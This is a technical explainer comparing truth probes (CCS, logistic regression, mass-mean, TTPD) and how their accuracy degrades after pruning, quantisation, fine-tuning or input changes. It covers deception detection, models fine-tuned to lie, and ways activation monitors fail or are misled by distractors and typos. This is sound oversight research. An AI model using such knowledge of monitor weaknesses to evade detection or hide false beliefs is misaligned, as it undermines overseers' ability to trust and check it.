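# How truth probes degrade when a language model is perturbed: supervised and unsupervised methods compared

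## What is a truth probe, and what does it mean to perturb the model it reads?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing that statement. Researchers build these probes mainly for oversight, because a model can output something false and the probe's prediction doesn't depend on that output. But a probe depends on the model that supplied its training data, and developers usually change their models by compressing them to save memory, training them further on new material, or replacing them with successors. Perturbing a model means making any change of this kind, whether for practical reasons or as a stress test. This report examines how well a probe still distinguishes true statements from false ones after such a change.

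### From a sentence to a score

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) includes the true statement "The city of Bhopal is in India" in its datasets. A language model processing this statement first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with the full stop as its own token. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. Weights are the numbers fixed by training, and activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it back in. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

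There is one activation vector for every token at every layer, several hundred for a short sentence, and a probe usually reads just one. In models of this kind a token position can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so the end of the sentence is the natural place to look. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a second run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations over the city's name, over the statement's last word and full stop, or at the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They interpreted the activations over the last word and full stop as holding the truth value of the whole statement. Bürger and colleagues also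 read the full stop, at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, because the gap between true and false activations was largest there relative to the spread within each class.

The Bhopal sentence is now a single vector $a$. A linear probe consists of a second vector $\theta$ of the same length and a constant $b$, and it computes

$$s = \theta^\top a + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A score $s$ of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A false statement such as "The city of Bhopal is in France" should ideally score around −2. The vector $\theta$ is the truth direction, and the whole probe is 4,097 numbers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), mass-mean probing, logistic regression and the polarity-aware method TTPD each find $\theta$ in a different way.

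"Truth" here means factuality. A statement's label depends on the world, but the probe reads only the model's activations, so it can only be right about facts the model has somehow stored. Marks and Tegmark therefore used simple statements that their models were very likely to handle.

### Why look inside, and where the labels run out

One reason to read a model's activations is that training can reward false output. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, note that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their misconceptions, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that its raters cannot detect. They attribute the problem to the training objective and doubt that larger models alone will solve it. But truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so the model may still have learned to represent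 it internally, and a probe could detect that representation even when the output is false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) places this work under "eliciting latent knowledge", the search for patterns in activations that correspond to the truth, and says the main difficulty lies in questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify.

A supervised probe needs statements whose truth value somebody knows, which is easy for statements about Indian cities but impossible for tasks beyond human ability. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to deal with this. Researchers can fit a probe on easy labelled questions and hope that it also works on hard ones, or they can use an unsupervised method such as CCS, which needs no labels. But if they want to find malicious code, for example,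 most of the available examples will probably be harmless, and without labels they can't balance the training set.

Labeling is harder when a probe is meant to detect deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that outputs a falsehood may be playing a role or repeating a reflex learned in training, or its prompt may have changed what it treats as true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) studied seven families of models fine-tuned to lie and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say, as lying requires.

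Cooney and colleagues also distinguish two uses for a lie detector. Their "weak hope" is that it can serve as one auditing tool among several, which requires only moderate signal. Their "strong hope" is that it can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. How much degradation is acceptable depends on the use, since a loss of accuracy that is tolerable for the first can make a detector unfit for the second.

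### The perturbations

The crudest perturbation is random noise. An experimenter adds small random numbers to the weights, which changes the model in the same way for every input, or to the activations, usually with new numbers for each statement.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and sparsity is the share that goes. A common method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of the activations that feed into it,

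$$A_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

and deletes the lowest-scoring ones in each layer without any retraining. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, pruned this way at 50% sparsity.

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Models normally use 16 bits per weight. A plain 4-bit code leaves sixteen possible values, and a 2-bit code leaves four. The more elaborate 2-bit methods in *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) encode weights in groups, so two bits is the average per weight. For example, two 8-bit codes for a group of eight weights use 16 bits in total, or two per weight.

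Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and includes the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Much of it now uses LoRA adapters, which leave the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learn a small correction $BA$ that is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into $W$. QLoRA, a variant, trains the adapter on top of a quantised model. Unlike compression, which aims to preserve what the model computes, fine-tuning aims to change it, and the procedure does not require the internal representation to stay the same.

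Distillation trains a second model (the student), typically a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of the first (the teacher). If the student's vectors have a different length from the teacher's, we cannot apply the old probe, because $\theta$ and $a$ now differ in length.

Finally, researchers can leave the model unchanged and perturb its input, by changing the topic of the statements, negating them, or adding a misleading preamble. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors barely changed the median malicious prompt's score on a simple linear probe, but lowered the score by at least 0.49 for the 5% of malicious prompts most affected. A probe that fails when only the input changes is fragile even on the unmodified model.

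### Refitted and frozen probes

There are two ways to test a probe after the original model $M$ is changed into an altered model $M'$, and they measure different things.

To refit a probe, the experimenter runs the training statements through $M'$, fits a new $\theta$ on the resulting activations, and tests it on $M'$. This measures whether a working probe can still be trained after the perturbation. Fu, Li and colleagues use this protocol in their pruning study. They also hold out one topic at a time, so a probe trained on animals, inventors and chemical symbols is tested on statements about cities, for example. Their scores before and after pruning therefore both include the drop in performance from moving to a new topic.

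A frozen probe keeps the $\theta$ and $b$ learned from $M$, and the experimenter applies it to activations from $M'$. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) formalizes this protocol and requires $M'$ to have the same architecture and tokenizer as $M$, so that layer 12, for example, refers to the same layer in both models. A company faces this situation when it changes a model that already has a monitor running on it. Most of the evidence on frozen probes comes from monitors for other things, such as harmful requests and private data, so it applies to truth probes only by analogy.

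An intermediate repair is to keep the probe's direction and reset only its threshold. Another is to learn a map from the perturbed model's activations back to the original model's.

### Three ways to fail

Perturbing the model may weaken the truth signal, making the activations for true and false statements more similar, either because the model has lost the facts or because it no longer represents them as true. The signal may also change direction without weakening, so that a probe using the old direction no longer detects it. Duan calls the first case erasure and the second drift.

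A frozen probe's accuracy can fall by the same amount whether a perturbation brings true and false statements closer together in the model's activations or changes the direction that separates them. Suppose, as an idealised case, that true and false activations form two round clouds of equal spread $\sigma$, with centres a distance $\Delta$ apart and the probe's threshold halfway between. A probe pointing from one centre to the other classifies a share $\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)$ of statements correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. With $\Delta = 2\sigma$, that is 84%. If a perturbation halves the distance, accuracy falls to 69%. If it instead keeps the distance but rotates the line between the centres by 60 degrees about its midpoint, the centres are only $\Delta\cos 60° = \Delta/2$ apart along the old direction, and the frozen probe again scores 69%. Refitting the probe distinguishes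 the two cases, because accuracy stays at 69% in the first and returns to 84% in the second. Real activations are less regular, but the same ambiguity arises.

The clouds can also slide together without rotating. Then the direction is still good and only the threshold is wrong.

The remaining kind of failure is that the signal is present but the fitting method does not find it. Unsupervised methods are the most likely to fail this way. CCS, for example, minimises a loss that does not use truth labels, and some other feature may satisfy it better than truth does. Fu, Li and colleagues saw what looks like this failure after pruning, when logistic regression still classified most statements correctly but CCS did little better than guessing on the same model. Labels do not fully prevent the problem. With a few hundred statements and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling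 of its training data, even a random one, so only accuracy on held-out statements counts.

In the pure cases, the pattern of results would be as follows.

| What happened | Frozen probe | Refitted with labels | Refitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal weakened | falls | falls | falls |
| The signal moved | falls | recovers | recovers |
| The unsupervised fit fails | holds | holds | falls |

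The bottom row means that an old CCS probe can outperform a new one on the same altered model. It also makes a poor score from a refitted CCS probe weak evidence that the signal has gone. Checking this requires comparison with a labelled probe on the same activations. Even the labelled probe's score is only a lower bound on how much signal remains, because a linear probe would miss any signal that survived in a non-linear form.

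### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Guessing gives 50% accuracy when half of the statements are true, which is the case in most test sets but rarely in ordinary use.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1, and no skill gives 0.5. Because only the order of the scores matters, any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUC unchanged; *proxymate* (2026) gives the short proof. Recalibration therefore cannot restore a ranking that a perturbation has scrambled. People more often miss the opposite problem, in which the ranking survives but the threshold fails. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, stress that an update which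 raises every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but pushes harmless inputs over the alarm threshold.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an overseer needs. For a probe that flags false statements, the experimenter sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of true statements, then measures the share of false statements it catches. With 1,000 true statements, the threshold sits near the score of the tenth most suspicious one, so it depends on only a handful of examples. After a perturbation, the result also depends on whether the experimenter keeps the old threshold or picks a new one on the perturbed model. Picking a new one restores the 1% rate by construction, which hides any increase in false alarms at the old threshold.

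To compare probes that start from different levels, one can use above-chance retention:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 50\%}{\text{accuracy before} - 50\%}.$$

If one probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and another's falls from 70% to 60%, the first loses twice as many points. But both keep half of their accuracy above the 50% expected by chance, so $R$ is 0.5 for each. A negative $R$ means that the probe now mislabels more than half of the statements.

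On 200 test statements, the sampling error in the second probe's new accuracy is about 3.5 points. This produces an error of about 0.17 in the retention ratio, twice that for the first probe. CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues score it both ways and keep the better result. Its accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and a worthless probe would average about 53% on 200 statements.

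Retention is also harder to interpret when the statements change. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) probes for numerical quantities. For one quantity, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on data unlike its training set. The raw scores were not enough to tell whether the model's representation had got worse or the new data carried less information about the quantity.

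## How does each method find its truth direction?

All four methods take one activation vector per statement and produce a direction $\theta$ and a threshold, but they differ in what else the experimenter has to supply. CCS needs pairs of opposite statements, logistic regression and mass-mean probing need true/false labels, and TTPD needs those labels plus a note of which statements contain a negation. A fair comparison also holds the layer fixed, because Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions vary a great deal from layer to layer.

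Some of the methods estimate not only $\theta$ but also averages and offsets from the data. These are part of the probe, and a later change to the model can make any of them out of date.

### Contrast-consistent search

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false, a constraint that few features other than truth satisfy. Burns and colleagues turned this constraint into a training objective that requires no labels.

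The experimenter takes a yes-no question, such as whether Bhopal is in India, and writes it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. Marks and Tegmark used statements instead of questions, pairing "The city of Bhopal is in India" with "The city of Bhopal is not in India", and "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y". The model processes both versions in each pair, which gives two activation vectors, $a^+$ and $a^-$.

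The two vectors differ in truth value, but they also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". That second difference is useless and very easy to find. A probe that gave probability 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would be perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and it would contain no information about truth. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise each side separately:

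$$\tilde a^+ = a^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde a^- = a^- - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the mean of all the "Yes" vectors and $\mu^-$ the mean of all the "No" vectors. Both groups now have their centre at zero, so no direction separates them on average. The truth signal survives because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. If "Yes" were always right, the subtraction would remove the truth signal as well. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they report that the method works without this.)

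A linear probe then gives each normalised vector a probability, $p = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde a + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the previous section. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2\Big].$$

The squared difference is the consistency term, and it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is the confidence term, and it is zero when at least one probability is zero. A few values show why CCS needs both terms.

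| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, and on the confidence term alone by giving every statement a probability of 0. The sum of the two terms is small only when the probe gives one statement in the pair a probability near 1 and the other near 0.

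Even after training, the two probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1, so Burns and colleagues average the two estimates of "Yes":

$$\tilde p = \tfrac12\big(p^+ + (1-p^-)\big).$$

If the "Yes" version gets 0.9 and the "No" version 0.3, the answer is "Yes" with a score of 0.8.

CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", because both orientations can have the same loss, as in the last two rows of the table. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ turns every $p$ into $1-p$, and the loss stays the same whenever each pair adds up to 1. Someone running a monitor can't score the probe both ways, so they have to choose an orientation. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels. "A and B" is true only when both parts are, so a batch of random conjunctions should contain more false statements than a batch of their parts. A few labelled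 examples would also be enough, since only the orientation is unknown.

Results vary between runs because training starts from random values of $\theta$ and the loss has more than one minimum. If $\theta$ is a good solution, so is $-\theta$, and halfway between them, at $\theta = 0$ and $b = 0$, every probability is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.25. Other minima can correspond to any feature that differs within pairs and switches sides from one question to the next. Having only a few hundred pairs in 4,096 dimensions makes this worse, because many unrelated directions then have a training loss close to zero.

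Burns and colleagues deal with this by training ten times from different starting points and keeping the run with the lowest loss. This discards runs that got stuck at a higher loss, but the run they keep may still have found some other feature with an equally low loss.

Burns and colleagues also describe a method related to CCS that has no random start. It subtracts $\tilde a^-$ from $\tilde a^+$ for each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and splits the pairs at zero. It always returns the same direction for a given set of pairs, up to sign. Like CCS, it depends on the model having evaluated whether the input is true. They list this as a limitation of CCS, which can succeed only where a probe trained with labels would also have succeeded.

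### Logistic regression

With labels, the objective can refer to truth directly. Let $y_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Logistic regression minimises

$$J = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where the sum is the classification loss and the last term is a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. A true statement costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most. The decision boundary is the set of points where $\theta^\top a + b = 0$. It is a flat surface at right angles to $\theta$, and changing $b$ slides it without turning it.

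During training, each statement shifts $\theta$ in proportion to its error, $y_i - p_i$. A true statement with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.4 has a weight of 0.6. The statements that are hard to classify therefore largely determine the direction.

This loss is convex, so the random start that affects CCS doesn't matter here as long as training runs to convergence. The penalty $\lambda$ does matter. In 4,096 dimensions, a few hundred statements are nearly always perfectly separable, and scaling up a separating $\theta$ then always lowers the classification loss. Without a penalty, there is therefore no best $\theta$, and $\theta$ grows without limit during training. As Marks and Tegmark note, its direction still converges to the maximum-margin separator, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest statements on either side. Only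 those nearest statements then determine the direction.

A very strong penalty instead keeps $\theta$ so small that every statement gets nearly the same probability. The true statements then all have about the same influence on the direction, as do the false ones, so the direction approaches the difference between the two class means, which is the mass-mean direction. Changing $\lambda$ therefore moves the probe's direction between that of the maximum-margin separator and that of the mass-mean probe.

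*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) attributes a model's behaviour to particular features that a probe relies on. It leaves logistic regression out of its main analysis because, with that method, the list of features would depend on an arbitrary choice of penalty.

Two papers that report how "logistic regression" holds up under perturbation may be describing rather different probes, because published recipes differ. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, an earlier truth-probe study used no regularization penalty. Burns and colleagues give their logistic regression both members of each contrast pair, so it has twice as many inputs as a probe that reads single statements. They treat it as a ceiling for CCS, not as a competitor.

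### Mass-mean probing

The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mm}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}.$$

The difference-of-means method uses only the mean activation of each class, so every statement in a class counts equally, however easy or hard it is to classify. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with logistic regression, which fits all the activations and may separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide.

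Marks and Tegmark centre the data and use no $b$, so the threshold sits at the overall mean of the dataset. This is halfway between the two class means only if half of the statements are true. If 90% were true, the threshold would lie nine-tenths of the way from the mean of the false statements to the mean of the true ones, and the probe would mislabel a large share of the true statements.

Applying $\sigma$ to the probe's score gives a number between 0 and 1, but its size depends on the units of the activations. If the two centres are 6 units apart and the threshold lies midway, a statement at the true centre scores 18, which $\sigma$ maps to almost exactly 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out more generally that passing a raw score through this function does not produce a calibrated probability. A value of 0.5 could mean either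 that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad.

Marks and Tegmark proposed this simple method because they think logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when that direction is clear. This can happen when an unrelated feature varies in the data and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The feature does not need to be correlated with truth.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Put the centre of the true statements at $(1, 0)$ and the centre of the false ones at $(-1, 0)$, so that truth lies along the horizontal axis. Let the other feature push statements back and forth along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, equally in both classes. Add a little noise, so that the covariance within each class, which records how the coordinates vary together, is

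$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mass-mean direction is $(2, 0)$, which lies along the truth axis. But for bell-shaped clouds with this spread, the direction that best separates the classes is $\Sigma^{-1}\theta_{\text{mm}}$, which is proportional to $(5, -4)$ and 39 degrees away. When the diagonal feature moves a statement by $(1, 1)$, the score of a probe along $(5, -4)$ changes by only 1, because the second coordinate cancels most of the shift from the first. This tilted probe classifies 77% of statements correctly, compared with 67% for the mass-mean probe.

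Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this tilted direction when data is unlimited and the two classes have equal covariance. So it is the better classifier here, but it gives a worse estimate of the direction in which the model represents truth.

The tilt is also available to the mass-mean probe. The covariance-corrected version scores a statement with

$$p = \sigma\big(\theta_{\text{mm}}^\top\,\Sigma^{-1} a\big),$$

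which is the classical method of linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark use it only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and use the plain version elsewhere, since the correction is tailored to how features vary in one particular dataset. It is also demanding to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few hundred statements leave it without an inverse, so in practice the experimenter has to use a substitute such as a pseudoinverse.

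Marks and Tegmark tested whether the mass-mean direction is closer to what the model uses than the directions found by logistic regression and CCS. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE" answers shifted. By their count, the mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the other two in seven of eight conditions, often by a wide margin. This supports their argument, but one of their controls complicates it. They fitted another mass-mean probe to separate likely from unlikely text, with no factual statements involved. This probe classified truth poorly, yet shifting activations along its direction also changed the answers a good deal, and they could not explain why. A large effect on the output is therefore not enough to identify a direction as truth.

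The mass-mean probe also has no protection against features that correlate with truth in the training data. If the true statements in a sample also tend to be more familiar, familiarity shifts the class means and becomes part of $\theta_{\text{mm}}$. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association", the sense in which "Beijing" and "China" belong together. Close association correlates with truth in simple affirmative statements about cities, but with falsehood when "not" is inserted.

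### TTPD

Bürger and colleagues built TTPD around this reversal. They give each statement a truth label $\tau$, which is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and a polarity $p$, which is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated ($p$ is no longer a probability here). They then approximate its activation as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the mean of the statement's dataset, and affirmative and negated statements about cities count as two datasets with separate means. $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive one, whose coefficient $\tau p$ makes it flip.

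"The city of Bhopal is in India" is true and affirmative, so $\tau = +1$, $p = +1$ and $\tau p = +1$. Its activation is the dataset mean plus $t_G$ plus $t_P$. Inserting "not" makes the statement false and negated, so $\tau = -1$ and $p = -1$, but $\tau p$ is still $+1$. The activation moves to the other side of the mean along $t_G$ and stays where it was along $t_P$. Here are all four combinations.

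| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |
| Bhopal is in France | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Bhopal is not in France | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |

The true affirmative statement and the false negated statement both have $+t_P$, so a probe that used $t_P$ alone would label the affirmative statements correctly and get every negated one wrong. In this example, the sign of $t_P$ depends only on whether the statement mentions the right country. This fits Marks and Tegmark's idea of close association but doesn't establish what $t_P$ represents. Some statements have no component along $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate only along $t_G$.

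To estimate the two vectors, they minimise the squared distance between the real activations and the approximation, summed over all training statements. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. For affirmative statements only the sum $t_G + t_P$ matters, and for negated ones only the difference $t_G - t_P$, so the problem splits in two. Let $D_A$ be the true mean minus the false mean among affirmative statements, averaged over topics, and $D_N$ the same for negated statements. If half of the statements in each dataset are true, and each dataset contributes equally, the solution is

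$$t_G = \tfrac14(D_A + D_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac14(D_A - D_N).$$

So $t_G$ is a difference of means, averaged over the two polarities. On training data with this balance, a mass-mean probe finds the same direction. The two methods differ when one polarity is more common. For example, with three affirmative statements for every negated one, the mass-mean direction becomes $2t_G + t_P$, while TTPD still estimates $t_G$ alone because it fits each polarity separately.

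The same algebra explains why a probe trained only on affirmative statements can break on negated ones. Its direction is $t_G + t_P$, and a true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P$ from its mean, so the statement's score is

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

The probe transfers if $t_G$ is the longer vector, is useless if the two are equally long, and gives reversed answers if $t_P$ is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three patterns inside LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles, and in later layers they aligned.

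CCS can get rid of $t_P$ without polarity labels if its pairs consist of a statement and its negation. After normalisation the two members of a pair lie at $\tau(t_G + t_P)$ and $\tau(-t_G + t_P)$, where $\tau$ is the truth label of the affirmative member. Their probabilities add up to 1 only if their scores are exact opposites, which requires

$$2\tau\,\theta^\top t_P + 2b = 0$$

for true and false statements alike. That is possible only if $b = 0$ and $\theta$ is at right angles to $t_P$. In this idealised case, the consistency term does by pairing what TTPD does with labels.

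A mean and two vectors only approximate real activations. To check the approximation, Bürger and colleagues averaged the true and the false activations within each dataset and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The two leading components closely matched $t_G$ and $t_P$, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93 (1 means the same direction). But when they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They concluded that individual topics have their own truth-related features, and they train on equal numbers of statements from each topic to keep these features out of $t_G$.

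A direction still needs a threshold. If the experimenter knows the mean of the test topic, it is enough to subtract it and take the sign of the projection onto $t_G$. For a single new statement on an unknown topic there is no such mean, and affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. TTPD therefore has a further stage. It uses logistic regression to find a polarity direction $u$ that points from negated to affirmative statements, projects each activation onto $t_G$ and $u$, and fits a second logistic regression to these two numbers:

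$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w_1\,t_G^\top a + w_2\,u^\top a + c\big).$$

The result is still a linear probe, with $\theta = w_1 t_G + w_2 u$, but the last stage fits only three numbers. The direction $u$ measures whether a statement is negated, whatever its truth value, which lets the threshold shift with polarity. It is different from $t_P$, which the classifier does not use. The sign of $t_P$ indicates truth only after it is multiplied by the polarity, and a linear probe cannot multiply two features. Bürger and colleagues say that using both truth directions could raise accuracy but would require a robust estimate of polarity.

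The final classifier has more than one form. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Bürger and colleagues also multiply the projection onto $t_G$ by the square root of the number of tokens, because the projections tended to shrink as statements got longer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad later restate TTPD without this scaling, as in the formula above. *Decodability is Not Causality* uses the simplest form, the sign of a centred activation's projection onto $t_G$. All three share a truth direction but set their thresholds differently, so a perturbation that shifts every activation by the same amount could affect them differently.

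*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) also uses the term "polarity-aware", but its method, PA-CCS, tests whether a CCS probe stays consistent when statements are negated, rather than finding a truth direction in a new way.

The direction that each of the four methods finds also depends on which statements are in the training set. Bürger and colleagues measure this by refitting each probe on many random samples of the data. For CCS, the spread between runs can also come from the random start.

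| Method | Labels needed | Pairs needed | What is optimised | Sources of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | None for $\theta$; one bit to decide which end means "true" | Yes | Consistency and confidence across pairs | Training sample, starting values |
| Logistic regression | True/false | No | Classification loss plus a penalty on large weights | Training sample; starting values only if training stops early |
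| Mass-mean | True/false | No | Nothing; the direction is a difference of means | Training sample |
| TTPD | True/false and polarity | No, but it needs both affirmative and negated statements | Squared error for $t_G$ and $t_P$, then classification loss for the polarity direction and the final classifier | Training sample |

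## Why would the methods fail at different rates?

All four methods use the same activations, so if a perturbation reduces one method's accuracy far more than another's, the difference must come from how each method sets its direction and threshold. Some of the evidence comes from experiments, and the rest comes from toy models in one or two dimensions, which illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate the size of its effect in a real language model.

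### Unsupervised fitting follows whatever stands out

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS with the claim that few features other than truth are consistent across contrast pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth at all. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that outputs

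$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The loss is at its minimum, and the probe outputs "Yes" exactly when the question has an even number of words.

A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. For any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that has the same loss and gives those answers. Wherever the first probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the new probe replaces both probabilities with one minus their value. This only changes the sign of $p^+ + p^- - 1$, which the consistency term squares, so that term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same, provided it rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use this symmetric version because the original term is biased downwards.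 Under the original loss, a probe forced to give every input the same probability would do best at 0.4.

These theorems allow the probe to be any function, whereas a linear probe can only use what the model represents along some direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the probe that training finds depends on things like the prompt and the optimiser. Their experiments test which feature that probe detects.

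In one experiment, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, received film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. The leading principal component of the pair differences now separated Banana prompts from Shed prompts. Many of the 50 CCS probes did the same, some perfectly, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

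Adding an opinion to the prompt misled the probes as much as adding a random word. When the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the paper notes that they may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the answer. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics, but the principal-component method was much less affected. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, was also more resistant, and showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

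Logistic regression worked well throughout. With T5-11B, it solved the task on one dataset while the unsupervised methods scored around chance, which resembles what happens after pruning. But the paper reports logistic regression's accuracy on its own training data, so its success is weak evidence that the signal was there.

### How a distractor gets in, and one way to remove it

It's odd that "Banana" matters at all. The word appears in both members of a pair, and CCS is supposed to respond only to what differs between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. If the model represents combinations of features along directions of their own, the difference between a "positive" ending and a "negative" one will not be the same in Banana prompts as in Shed prompts. Call the two differences $u_B$ and $u_S$. The usual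 normalisation subtracts their average, which leaves

$$+\tfrac12(u_B - u_S) \ \text{in Banana pairs}, \qquad -\tfrac12(u_B - u_S) \ \text{in Shed pairs}.$$

This remainder switches sides from one question to the next, just as truth does, so CCS can settle on it.

Their remedy, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. If the Banana and Shed pairs fall into different clusters, the method subtracts $u_B$ from the Banana pairs and $u_S$ from the Shed pairs, leaving no remainder. The results on Mistral-7B were as follows.

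| Distractor | Unsupervised method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Leading component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Leading component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

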